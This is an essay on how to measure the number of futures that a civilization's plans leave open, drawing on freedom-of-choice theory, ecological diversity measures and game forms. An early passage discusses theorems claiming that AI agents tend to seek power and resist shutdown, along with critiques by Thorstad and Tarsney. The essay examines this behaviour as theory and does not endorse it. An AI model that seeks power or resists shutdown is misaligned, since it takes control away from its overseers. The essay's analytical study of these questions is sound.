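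Plan A includes a relabelled copy of Plan B, with F2 in place of W and F3 in place of P. So Plan A can't lose the vote, whatever anyone believes about the six futures, even for the belief under which Plan B won by 3 to 2. That belief has 60 versions, since any of the six futures could be always worst, and any three of the other five could be equally good. Plan A scores higher in 24 versions, Plan B scores higher in 10, and the plans tie in 26.

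The belief we began with is one of the ten versions. In another, F2 is always the worst future, while F1, the dictatorship and the pastoral society are always equally good. Hardly anyone would take that version seriously, but its vote counts as much as any other. Because the vote treats every reshuffling of values alike, it leaves out the same information about what the futures are as the simple count, which treats every option alike.

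Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshufflings may be likelier than others and that designers of AI systems usually try to specify good goals, although they think it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. They also show that the average across goals and the majority of goals can favor different moves. In one small environment, the first move that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is the best move for only a third of goals. The average can still favor that move because it takes account of how much each goal gains.

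In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad presses the objection further. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values on which robbery is the better choice, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most reshufflings of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. People learn their values, and learning does not pick from the reshufflings at random. Thorstad thinks the same holds for capable AI systems whose training is imperfect but reasonably well chosen.

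Thorstad also imagines a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that, for most goals, going to Dreamland is at least as likely to be best as anything else. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could prevent agents from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, which was that shutdown is only one state among many.

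This seems right, and it applies directly to futures. A plan that could lead to a civilization of idle simulations, differing only in which sheep they count, would beat almost any other plan in the vote. A strategist can avoid that verdict only by judging that the simulations are not worth telling apart.

She might answer that she really doesn't know what people will want in a thousand years. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much follows from this kind of ignorance. His only assumptions about where the agent's values come from are that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as every reshuffling of it, that no assignment is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally.

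Some comparisons still hold. Tarsney describes each situation by its lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. If one situation's lotteries include a relabelled copy of another's, an agent with random values is at least as likely to choose the first situation. Plan A therefore does at least as well as Plan B if a civilization can bring about any open future with certainty.

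But he also proves that no ranking of all situations can predict, from these assumptions alone, which of any two such an agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of partial control, which we can apply to six futures. Suppose one institution lets a civilization veto a single future, after which the other five are equally likely. Another lets it favour a single future, which then has a chance of 3/8, while each of the others has a chance of 1/8. Whether a generation should prefer the veto depends on how easy it is to please:

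| What the generation wants | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the power to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Any future except one (value 1 for five futures, 0 for the other) | 1 | 0.875 |
| Only one future (value 1 for that future, 0 for the rest) | 0.2 | 0.375 |

Both rows leave open which future is the special one, so both are consistent with ignorance about which futures people will like. But they differ in how many futures people will like, and ignorance doesn't settle which number is right. Tarsney concludes that predicting such choices can require substantive information about the process that generates the values. He makes a partial exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. This exception is unlikely to help compare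 real plans, which give a civilization more control over some things and less over others.

### Futures that are hard to reach

A plan rarely leaves a future fully open or fully closed. A strategist therefore has to decide whether a barely reachable future counts in full, in proportion to its probability, or according to how hard it is to reach.

If every reachable future counts in full, however unlikely, a plan that gives a civilization a one-in-a-million chance of achieving each of a thousand exotic societies scores 1,000, while a plan that secures three good federations scores 3. Turner and colleagues notice a similar problem with POWER. Some course of action would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They imagine an agent with an astronomically large number of possible actions. If it goes left, it can easily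 reach either of two final states. If it goes right, it can reach any of three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action, which the agent will almost certainly never find. Going right has more POWER, although going left gives the agent more control in practice.

Their solution is to calculate POWER from the best course of action the agent knows about. With evenly spread random rewards, the agent's POWER before it moves is 1/2 when it knows nothing, 3/4 when it can find three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it can find them all. If this measure were applied to civilizations, knowledge would be a source of options. A possible future would not count until somebody had some idea of how to bring it about, which would exclude futures that nobody can yet describe.

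A measure that weights futures by probability has to use the chance that the civilization would reach each future if it tried. If it used the probability that each future will happen, every plan would get the same score, because the probabilities of all the possible futures add up to 1. The chance of succeeding depends heavily on where the civilization begins. The table gives invented chances for the six futures and adds them up for each plan.

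| Starting point | F1 | F2 | F3 | D | W | P | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| A pastoral society | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Weighting futures by their chance of success favours the status quo, because small changes are usually easier to make than large ones. A strategist in a federation would favour the plan that offers more federations, and one in a pastoral society would favour the plan that keeps pastoral life possible. This is a problem for a strategist who wants to keep futures open because her own society might be on the wrong path. But if every future counts in full, however unlikely, a plan gets no credit for making an unlikely future easier to reach and no blame for making one nearly impossible. Thorstad reports a similar point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that a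 bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain.

Arrow's measure can include the chance of success without adding up the weights, but the score then depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose, under the belief that gave Plan B a score of 3 and Plan A a score of 2, that F1 is certain to succeed, while an attempt at the world state succeeds 40% of the time and an attempt at the pastoral society 10%. If a failed attempt leaves the civilization in F1, it loses nothing by trying, and Plan B scores about 2.28. If a failed attempt ends in dictatorship, which scores 0, the civilization will usually settle for F1, and Plan B scores about 2.03. Almost all of the advantage of keeping radical futures open can disappear if the attempts are dangerous.

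Some futures are hard to reach even though nothing would stop a determined society. Cote argues that standard measures of freedom overlook this because they treat each option as simply available or not. Someone can resist a strong temptation, but resisting is harder than giving in, and she may fail despite her resolve. He therefore proposes measures that treat options as more or less accessible, and says that measures without such degrees overestimate the freedom some sets of options offer. An industrial society could choose pastoral life at any time, but it would have to give up medicines and comforts year after year, and most people would probably abandon the attempt. Grading futures by difficulty would make the pastoral future count for little, even if no law or enemy stood in the way.

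Whether that is fair depends on why giving up industry is hard. If people would go back to their machines because they had learned that pastoral life was worse, the difficulty is a reason to think that P serves few purposes. If they would go back because of a craving they wished they didn't have, the difficulty may be a reason to help them resist the craving. A measure that only recorded how hard the change was would lower P's weight equally in both cases.

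Cote develops a second kind of grading, based on how robustly an option is available, meaning how much would have to change before the option disappeared. This matters most when a person can do as she likes only because someone more powerful permits it. Suppose two treaties allow a civilization to choose any of the six futures, but one of them lets a single council withdraw that permission at will. The treaties score equally on a count of open futures, and also on Arrow's measure if the council is very unlikely to act. A measure of robustness rates the treaty with the council lower, because a single decision could remove the options.

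This grading can also favour the status quo, since laws, money and habits tend to support existing ways of life, while a radical alternative may depend on a few enthusiasts. It also needs a measure of distance between the actual world and other possible ones, which Cote sets out to construct. Someone has to decide whether a coup is a bigger change than a drought, and people who trust the council will place a betrayal by it further from the actual world than people who don't.

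## Weighting futures by how different they are

How much choice two futures offer together also depends on how different they are. In Pattanaik and Xu's travel example, someone who already has a blue car gains more from a train than from a red car. The three federations in Plan A are more like the two cars, yet the simple count gives Plan A a full point for each. The discount for similarity has to depend on what else a plan leaves open, so it cannot be a lower weight set in advance for every federation. F1 is also in Plan B, where nothing resembles it, and there it seems to deserve a full point.

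A *diversity measure* gives less weight to options that resemble others in the set, so it needs information about which options are alike. This is usually a *similarity* for each pair, a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same).

### Classes, ranges, neighbours and attributes

Martin van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reviews several proposals, including one by Pattanaik and Xu (2000). Their evaluator judges only whether each pair of options is similar. She then sorts a set into as few groups as possible, with all the members of a group similar to one another, and scores the set by the number of groups. If she thinks the federations resemble one another and nothing else, Plan A scores 2 and Plan B scores 3. But if F1's taxes resemble F2's, and F2's resemble F3's, while F1's and F3's are far apart, the federations need two groups and the plans tie at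 3.

Van Hees objects that a yes-or-no judgment of similarity is too coarse. A blue train differs much less from a red bus than from red wine, but if the evaluator judges both pairs dissimilar, the measure treats them as offering equal choice.

*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares sets by their range. An evaluator places each option on one or more numerical scales and measures the set's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every option. On a single scale, this is the distance between the two extremes. Suppose an evaluator scores futures from 0 to 10 by how centralised power is, with P at 1, the federations at 3, 4 and 5, W at 7 and D at 10. Plan A spans 7 points, 5 of which come from the dictatorship, and Plan B spans 6. If the evaluator uses energy consumption instead, with P at 1 and everything else between 8 and 9, Plan A spans at most 1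 point and Plan B at least 7.

If freedom is measured by the range of available options, options between the extremes add nothing to it. Van Hees imagines two countries where every opinion falls on a scale from left to right. In one, people may express only the extremes, and in the other they may also express many positions in between. He finds it odd to say that the two countries have equal freedom of speech. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result because she thinks freedom of speech depends mainly on which extremes are permitted. Van Hees replies that a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions would then have less freedom of speech than one that allows only the two extremes.

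In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure that uses each option's distance from its nearest neighbour. To score a set S, the evaluator removes an option x, scores the rest, and adds the distance d from x to the closest option that remains. Different removals can give different totals, and she takes the highest:

V(S) = maxₓ [V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)]

Suppose a single option scores 1, futures with nothing in common are at distance 1, and two federations with similarity s are at distance 1 − s. Plan A scores 1 for F1, 1 for D, and 1 − s each for F2 and F3, for a total of 4 − 2s. Plan B scores 3, so Plan A scores higher when s is below 1/2.

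In the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's approach, an evaluator lists the attributes that matter, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of all those that at least one option in the set has. Suppose she lists being federal, having one central government, having elected rulers, having an unelected ruler, being industrial and living with low technology, and gives each a weight of 1. Only Plan A includes a future with an unelected ruler, and only Plan B includes one with low technology. Both plans include the other four attributes, so they tie at 5. The ranking then depends on whether she decides to give more weight to having an unelected ruler or to living with low technology.

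### A formula from ecology

Ecologists have a similar problem with species. A meadow of ten dramatically different plants seems more diverse than a meadow of ten grasses. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain a family of measures that Leinster had developed with Christina Cobbold. The *diversity of order q* of a community is

D = [Σᵢ pᵢ · (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1)]^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ · pⱼ

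Species i makes up a share pᵢ of the community, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between species i and j. (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between species i and an individual picked at random, which Leinster and Meckes call the species' ordinariness. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness of the community, and q determines which kind of average to use. At q = 0, rare species matter as much as common ones, and as q grows, the most ordinary species dominate. The formula is undefined at q = 1 and at infinity, but its values approach limits there.

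If n species have equal shares and nothing in common, their diversity is n at every order. A diversity of 2.5 therefore means about as much variety as two and a half wholly different species.

We can apply the formula to the two plans by giving all the futures in a plan equal shares and setting the similarity to s between any two federations and 0 between any other two futures.

1. In Plan A, each future has a share of 1/4. A federation resembles itself fully and the two others to degree s, so its ordinariness is (1 + 2s)/4. The dictatorship's is 1/4.
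2. At order 0, the formula adds up each share divided by the matching ordinariness. The federations contribute 3/(1 + 2s) and the dictatorship contributes 1.
3. In Plan B, every share and every ordinariness is 1/3, so the diversity is 3 at every order.

Plan A therefore leads at order 0 if 1 + 3/(1 + 2s) is more than 3, which holds when s is below 1/4. At order 2, diversity is 1 divided by the arithmetic mean of the ordinariness values. For Plan A that is 8/(2 + 3s), so it leads when s is below 2/9. At infinite order, Plan A's diversity is 4/(1 + 2s), and it leads when s is below 1/6.

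| Similarity between federations | Plan A, order 0 | Plan A, order 2 | Plan A, infinite order | Plan B, every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 0.24 | 3.03 | 2.94 | 2.70 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.29 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 1.43 | 3 |

It isn't obvious how to tell a similarity of 0.2 from one of 0.3. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) suggests a more intuitive question: how diverse is a community of two equally common species? If their similarity is s, the formula gives a diversity of 2/(1 + s) at every order. An evaluator can likewise ask how many wholly different futures a choice between two federations is equivalent to. At order 0, Plan A scores higher if her answer is more than 1.6, and Plan B scores higher if it is less.

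Plan A's lead also depends on counting the dictatorship. Without it, Plan A scores 3/(1 + 2s) at order 0, which is below 3 for any positive similarity. The dictatorship adds 1 to the score, while each federation adds only 1/(1 + 2s). Diversity measures give the most weight to the futures that least resemble the others, and a future may be unlike the others because it is terrible.

### The same maximum at every order

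Strategists would need a way to choose the order q. Leinster and Meckes compare a community of four bird species, one of which dominates, with a balanced community of three. The community of four is more diverse at order 0 but less diverse at infinite order. Ecologists have taken different positions on which is more diverse, depending on their purposes, and Leinster and Meckes do not try to settle the question.

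Choosing the shares is a bigger problem. An ecologist can find each species' share by counting birds, but the futures that a plan leaves open have no obvious shares. If the shares were the relative probabilities of futures in which civilization survives, the measure would ignore the risk of extinction. Leinster and Meckes point out that diversity doesn't change if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, since the proportions stay the same. Equal shares avoid this, but closing futures can then raise the score. If the federations have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, Plan A scores 1.70 at order 2. If it closed F2 and F3, it would score 2, because the dictatorship's share would rise from a quarter to a half.

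Leinster and Meckes prove a theorem that removes both choices. For a fixed list of species, one distribution of shares gives the highest diversity at every order, and this *maximum diversity* has the same value at every order. The theorem requires only that similarities are not negative, that each species has some similarity to itself, and that i resembles j as much as j resembles i.

- For any q between 0 and 1, some best distribution makes all the species present equally ordinary.
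- If they are all equally ordinary, every kind of average gives the same result, so the diversity of that distribution is the same at every order.
- The diversity of any other distribution never rises as q rises. A distribution with constant diversity that is best at a low order is therefore best at all higher orders, and Leinster and Meckes extend this to order 0 by letting q shrink towards it.

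If the federations have a similarity of 0.5, Plan A reaches its maximum when each federation has a share of 1/5 and the dictatorship has 2/5. Every future then has an ordinariness of 2/5, so the maximum is 2.5. For other similarities s, the maximum is 1 + 3/(1 + 2s), which is also the diversity at order 0 with equal shares. The two match because of a lemma that Leinster (2009) proves in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity*. It shows that, at order 0, the diversities of groups with nothing in common add up, however the shares are divided between the groups. So the ranking of the plans changes at s = 1/4 whatever q an evaluator would have picked.

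Opening a new future can never lower the maximum, since the best distribution can give it a share of 0, but it may not raise the maximum either. If a plan leaves open W and P, which have nothing in common, and then adds a compromise with a similarity of 0.6 to each, the maximum stays at 2, because giving the compromise any share would make the set less diverse. Leinster and Meckes note that maximising diversity can eliminate a species, and admit that this may seem counterintuitive. Van Hees made the same complaint about moderate opinions. If later generations disagree about W and P, the compromise might be the only future they could all accept.

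Even without q and the shares, someone still has to supply the similarities. *Entropy and Diversity* warns that different sets of similarities may produce opposing results. It adds that treating all species as completely dissimilar is also a choice, and rests on assumptions as much as any other. The simple count makes this choice by treating all futures as completely dissimilar.

Even if evaluators agreed on the similarities, their choice of measure could change which plan ranks higher. Weitzman's measure favours Plan A until s reaches 1/2, while maximum diversity switches to Plan B at 1/4. At a similarity of 0.4, Weitzman's measure therefore favours Plan A and maximum diversity favours Plan B. An evaluator would need a reason to prefer one measure, such as a view about whether a third federation should add as much as the second, as it does on Weitzman's measure, or less.

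### Whether similarity can be value-free

Biologists can base similarity scores on natural facts about species. Leinster and Meckes mention the percentage of DNA that two species share, their places in a taxonomy (two species might score 0.8 if they share a genus and 0.5 if they share only a family), and the proportion of evolutionary time that passed before they diverged. The last of these carries over to futures fairly well. The similarity of two futures could be the proportion of the period under study that passes before they diverge.

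Suppose the civilization in Plan A chooses between a federation and a dictatorship now, and between the three tax systems in a century. Over 200 years, the federations have a similarity of 0.5, and Plan B has the higher maximum diversity. Over 1,000 years, their similarity is 0.1, and Plan A has the higher maximum diversity. The ranking switches at 400 years. The definition contains no ethical terms, and anyone with a timeline could apply it, but someone has to choose the period. It also treats the federations as more different the longer they have been apart, even if they still differ only on tax.

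A theorem by Satosi Watanabe explains why a measure of difference can't simply take everything about the futures into account, without picking out DNA or dates. The theorem treats every possible group of objects as a property that its members share. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) reports that any two of n objects belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups, whatever the objects are. Six futures form 64 groups, counting the empty one. F1 and F2 share 16 of them, and so do F1 and the dictatorship. Watanabe named the result after Andersen's ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

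The theorem also affects Nehring and Puppe's measure. If an evaluator does not favor any attribute, and so gives every possible group of futures the same weight, a plan that leaves k of the n futures open scores 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Plan A scores 60 and Plan B scores 56. For a given list of futures, this score always ranks plans by how many futures they leave open, so it gives the same ranking as the simple count and has the same problem with the blue and red cars.

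The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in 1972, calling similarity "an imposture, a quack". *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) suggests comparing people's mental representations of objects instead of the objects themselves. Real objects may have infinitely many properties in common, but the representations do not. Similarity then means how alike things appear to us. That seems a good answer for a psychologist, but a strategist would still have to decide whose representations to use, and people's ideas about which futures are alike probably depend on what they want from those futures.

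Weighting properties by simplicity looks more neutral, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* proposes giving a group more weight if a shorter computer program can generate it. A language with a built-in term for "elected" has a short program for the group that contains the federations and the world state, while a language with a built-in term for "industrial" instead has one for the group that also includes the dictatorship. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs but can matter for the short ones needed to divide six futures into groups.

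### Physical overlap

Carter denies that diversity should play a separate role in measuring freedom, because he thinks his physical grid already accounts for it. Someone who can choose among 21 brands of detergent doesn't seem much freer than someone who can choose among 7 types. According to Cote, Carter explains this by saying that the 21 brands are 21 ways of doing the same thing. Washing clothes with any of them brings about nearly the same events in nearly the same places. Carter counts a shared region of space and time only once, so the extra brands add little. Similarly, a blue car and a red car would take a traveller along the same road, while a train would not.

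Cote argues that overlap and similarity only happen to coincide in these cases. In many Italian cities, he says, the only affordable restaurants he could find served pizza or pasta. Eating at one pizzeria hardly overlaps with eating at another, because they are in different buildings and have different chairs and cutlery. In a cosmopolitan city, eating at a Thai restaurant may overlap more with eating at a Korean one next door, yet the cosmopolitan city plainly offers more variety.

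Very different activities can also overlap almost completely in physical terms. At his computer, Cote can watch a film, mark essays, play chess or read about the history of hubcap manufacturing. These activities call for different skills and serve different interests, but they all consist of sitting in the same spot while the computer changes some bits.

Carter could reply that someone who can reach pizzerias all over a city can go to more places, and that this is part of her freedom. That seems fair, but he would then be defending the measure without claiming that it tracks variety. The problem is probably worse for futures, because a federation and a dictatorship on the same planet could overlap much more than two federations on different planets.

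### Van Hees's impossibility results

Even with agreed distances between options, it is hard to say how much a new option adds to a set. Van Hees tries to repair Pattanaik and Xu's axioms by making an option's contribution depend on its distance from the set it joins. He keeps the axiom that all single options offer equal freedom and considers four others:

- *Restricted independence.* If two sets tie and both gain the same new option, the set that was further from the option now offers more freedom, and if the distances are equal they still tie. If one set already offered more and is at least as far from the new option as the other is, it still offers more afterwards.
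- *Restricted composition.* The same holds when the two sets gain different options.
- *Weak restricted composition.* If a single set can gain either x or y, gaining x offers at least as much freedom as gaining y exactly when x is at least as far from the set as y.
- *Insensitivity to small differences.* There are two positive thresholds, η and a larger one κ. Gaining an option at least κ away from everything in the set offers at least as much freedom as gaining one within η of something in the set.

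The distance from an option to a set could mean, for example, the distance to the set's nearest member or the average distance to all its members. Most of the results also need a *string*, meaning options that can be lined up so that neighbours are equally far apart and any other distance is the sum of the steps in between. Holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks form a string of length 4. If the options include what the middle column of the table describes, no ranking can meet the requirements in the right-hand column.

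| Distance from an option to a set | The options include | Requirements that no ranking meets |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest member | A string of length 4 or more | Equal treatment of single options and restricted independence |
| To the nearest member | A string of length 4 or more | Weak restricted composition and transitivity |
| To the furthest member | A string of length 4 or more | Equal treatment of single options and restricted independence |
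| A weighted average of nearest and furthest | A string of length 5 or more | Equal treatment of single options and restricted composition |
| The average, or the sum, of the distances to all members | A string of length 3 with steps of at least κ, and a further option just beyond one end, within η of it | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences |
| The nearest distance times c, plus the sum times c′ | A string of 2j − 1 options with steps of m, at least κ, and a further option at a distance h, at most η, beyond one end | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences |

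In the last row, c and c′ are positive. The result also requires j² − 3j + 2 + h(2j − 2)/m to be greater than c(m − h)/(c′m), which holds if the string is long enough.

The holiday example shows how the contradictions arise when distance is measured to the nearest member. If someone can go for one week or four, adding a two-week holiday is worth as much as adding a three-week one, because each is one week from its nearest neighbour. So {1, 2, 4} ties with {1, 3, 4}. If they can go for three weeks or four, adding a one-week holiday is worth more than adding a two-week one, because the first is two weeks from its nearest neighbour and the second is only one. So {1, 3, 4} beats {2, 3, 4}, and if the ranking is transitive, {1, 2, 4} must beat {2, 3, 4}. But if they can go for two weeks or four, the one-week and three-week holidays are each one week from their nearest neighbour, so {1, 2, 4} must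 tie with {2, 3, 4}.

The contradiction seems to come from reducing a new option's contribution to one number that ignores most of the set. Van Hees shows that ranking sets by the sum of all the distances within them can satisfy all his axioms except insensitivity to small differences, but this ranking rewards near-duplicates. If a set has two futures, at 0 and 10 on some scale, adding a third at 5 increases the sum by 5 + 5 = 10, while adding one at −0.01, almost identical to the future at 0, increases it by 0.01 + 10.01 = 10.02.

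Cote summarises the result for nearest distances as if it held for any four options, but it requires the options to form a string. If all the options are equally far apart, the simple count satisfies the axioms. The six futures in Plans A and B don't contain a string of length 4 either, because such a string needs three different distances and any two of these futures are at a distance of either 1 or 1 − s. Strings appear when futures vary by degree. For example, civilizations that settle space out to 1, 2, 3 and 4 light years form a string, and long-term plans usually involve many choices of that sort.

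The results do not rule out every diversity measure, and van Hees takes them as support for approaches that start from different axioms. If a single holiday scores 1 and each week of difference counts as 1, Weitzman's measure gives {1, 2, 4} a score of 5 and {2, 3, 4} a score of 4. It avoids the contradiction because it can score sets differently even when their new options were equally far from the nearest old one.

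### Combining diversity with value

Someone who accepts that similarity reflects what people care about could build their values into the measure openly. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, do this for a person's capability set, Sen's term for the lives that are really open to her. They describe each life by its levels on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment or mobility, and assume that more is always better. The measure covers every point that some life in the set matches or exceeds on all dimensions:

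score = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

The integral runs over all these points a. The function v measures how good the person thinks a life is, and φ sets how strongly high values count. An option adds nothing if another matches or beats it in every way. For example, someone who can walk to work gains nothing from also being able to hop there on one leg. An option that is better than the rest in some new combination of dimensions always raises the score, which Fayard and colleagues present as an advantage over earlier attempts to combine diversity with value.

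The comparison covers three sets of lives. Each life has a level on each of two dimensions, and its value is the sum of the two levels. Set A offers only the life (10, 3). Set B offers eight modest lives spread evenly from (1, 8) to (8, 1). Set C offers (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| φ(v) | Set A | Set B | Set C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 | B |
| v | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
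| v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |

Each choice of φ ranks a different set first, although the value of every life is the same under all three. Fayard and colleagues regard φ as part of the person's own attitude to freedom and leave how to determine it to future work. This is reasonable for one person, who can be asked. A civilization would have to settle on one φ and one v for people who disagree about both.

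### Splitting an option again

Diversity weighting solves the problem of duplicates. Splitting the elected world state into three constitutional types raises Plan B's simple count from 3 to 5. Its maximum diversity rises to 2 + 3/(1 + 2t), where t is the similarity between the types, so at t = 0.9 it reaches only 3.07. Adding more variants has a limited effect, because k variants with similarity s to one another count as k/(1 + (k − 1)s) futures, which stays below 1/s when s is less than 1. If s is 0.5, a thousand federations count as slightly less than two wholly different futures. Leinster and Meckes make the same point about ecology, where the division into species may be somewhat artificial but accounting for similarity mitigates this.

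It may even be possible to measure humanity's remaining options without listing them. *Entropy and Diversity* notes that ecologists can estimate diversity at orders 2, 3 and so on without classifying organisms into species, as long as they can say how similar any two individuals are. Order 2, for instance, needs only the average similarity of randomly drawn pairs. A strategist could try the same with pairs of complete futures, but she would need a rule for drawing them at random. Drawing futures uniformly by the radius of the settled region gives different pairs from drawing them uniformly by its volume.

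If she keeps the list, the judgments that used to determine how finely she divided the futures now determine the similarities. A constitutional lawyer might put t at 0.2, while a herder who sees all three world states as the same distant government would put it at 1. Suppose they agree that the federations have a similarity of 0.1, which gives Plan A a maximum diversity of 3.5. Plan B then scores 4.14 with the lawyer's similarities and 3 with the herder's. They are no closer to agreeing on a plan than when they argued over how many options to list, but they can now see that the ranking changes at t = 0.5 and argue about whether t is above or below that.

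## Deciding whose options are counted

Even if the constitutional lawyer and the herder agreed on how alike the three world states are, they could still disagree about whose options the score should describe. The scores for Plans A and B have so far treated the civilization as a single chooser. An evaluator could instead score each group within it, such as a country or a generation, or each person, and then combine the scores. The results can differ widely, because a civilization may have many options that almost none of its members can take.

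### One ruler or a billion voters

Suppose a ruler completely controls a civilization of a billion people, himself included, and can bring about any of the six futures in Plans A and B. In another civilization of the same size, the constitution permits only the three federations, and citizens choose among them by majority vote. If we treat each civilization as a single chooser, the ruler's civilization has six options and the voters' has three.

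Adding up each person's options doesn't correct this. The ruler can choose among six futures, and each of his subjects has one option, whichever future he picks. Each voter under the constitution also has one option in practice, because her vote almost never decides the result. In a population of a billion, the total is a billion and five under the ruler and a billion under the constitution.

Scoring groups does show the difference. Any majority of the voters can choose among three futures, while no group without the ruler can choose at all, however large.

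An evaluator who cares about individuals could instead count the options open to each person, such as the jobs she could take and the opinions she could publish. Most people would have more of these in a federation than in a dictatorship. But this count does not measure how many futures a plan leaves open. A plan that permitted only one future, a federation with generous personal freedoms, could outscore a plan that left all six open. The evaluator would be recommending the future with the most personal freedom, based on a view about what makes a future good.

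### What each can do and what all can do

Adding up individual options also goes wrong when people's choices interfere with one another. In 1983 the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick it up and leave, but the door lets out only one person and then locks for good. Nobody is trying to leave, so each person is free to go, but they can't all go. Cohen called a group collectively unfree to do something if it is impossible for all its members to do it. He thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, since many could escape by opening a small business, but only as long as most of the others didn't try.

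Each of the ten people in the room can leave or stay, so their individual scores of 2 add up to 20. The total would also be 20 if the door stayed open for everyone. The two cases differ only when we count what the ten can do together. With the faulty door, which lets only one person out, there are 11 possible results, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does. With an open door there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

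Hillel Steiner drew a stronger conclusion from such conflicts. He argued in the 1990s that being free to act means controlling the space and objects the act requires, so one person's gain in liberty is another's loss. If he is right, a society can redistribute liberty but never increase the total, so plans can be compared by how they distribute liberty but not by how much they provide in total.

Repairing Cohen's door frees ten people, which seems to be a counterexample to Steiner. But if a jailer installed the faulty door, he loses his power to confine them, and Steiner can count that as the matching loss. If a rockfall jammed it, nobody loses anything. Steiner would answer that nobody gains any liberty either, because on his account only other people can make us unfree. That may be a defensible view of liberty between people, but a strategist also wants to count the options a civilization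 gains when it cures a disease or learns to deflect an asteroid.

Economists describe interfering choices with a *game form*, a set of rules that assigns an outcome to every combination of choices without specifying anyone's preferences. The power of a person or group is the set of ways it can narrow the outcome, whatever everyone else does. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets 2009) gives an example with three players and five outcomes, v to z. In the table, Player 2 chooses the row and Player 3 chooses the column. Each cell contains two outcomes, and Player 1 chooses either the left one in every cell or the right one in every cell.

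| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | y or w | z or z | z or z |
| t | w or v | x or w | z or z |
| u | y or w | x or v | x or v |

If Player 1 picks the left-hand outcomes, the result is w, x, y or z, depending on the others. If he picks the right-hand ones, it is v, w or z. So the best he can do alone is to narrow five outcomes to three, and the same is true of the other two players. Players 2 and 3 together can guarantee z, for instance by choosing s and c, but they can't guarantee any other outcome. Player 1 can't guarantee any single outcome with only one partner. All three together can bring about any of the five. You couldn't find out that the group has five options by adding up the players' individual powers.

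Bervoets ranks game forms by the smallest number of outcomes to which a player can narrow the result, with fewer being better. This measures how far she can predict the outcome, which he acknowledges is only part of freedom. A player who gets the same outcome whatever she does can predict it perfectly but has no choice. He adds that, as far as he knew, economists who study the power to narrow outcomes had not produced a way to compare game forms by how much of that power people have.

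Suppose one group can guarantee either of two whole futures, F1 or the dictatorship. Then nobody outside the group can guarantee any future, because the group could always bring about a different one. So if we count only what people can guarantee, two separate groups can never both have a choice. An evaluator who wants to credit both with options has to count what each could bring about if the other behaved as expected, and people may disagree about what to expect.

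### Two groups, three rules

Suppose the civilization consists of coastal and highland states. Under Plan A, the coast decides alone among F1, F2, F3 and D, and everyone expects it to choose F1. The coast therefore has four options and the highlands have one. Under Plan B, everyone expects F1 to continue, but the coast could found the world state and the highlands could lead a return to pastoral life. If both tried, they would block each other and F1 would remain. Each side therefore has two options. There are at least three simple ways to combine these numbers.

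| Rule | Plan A (4 and 1) | Plan B (2 and 2) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | Plan A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | Plan B |
| Product | 4 | 4 | Tie |

If the measure is the sum of every group's options, a future lost by the highlands cancels out a future gained by the coast. This seems wrong when the lost future was the only alternative the highlands had. Using the minimum, which counts only the group with the fewest options, prevents such trades, but it would also rule out taking one option from a group with three to give a thousand more to a group with four. If the measure is the product, halving one group's options exactly cancels out doubling another's.

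When the groups choose independently, the product can be read as the number of combined results. But in Plan B they don't, and their four combinations lead to only three futures, because F1 results both when neither group acts and when both do.

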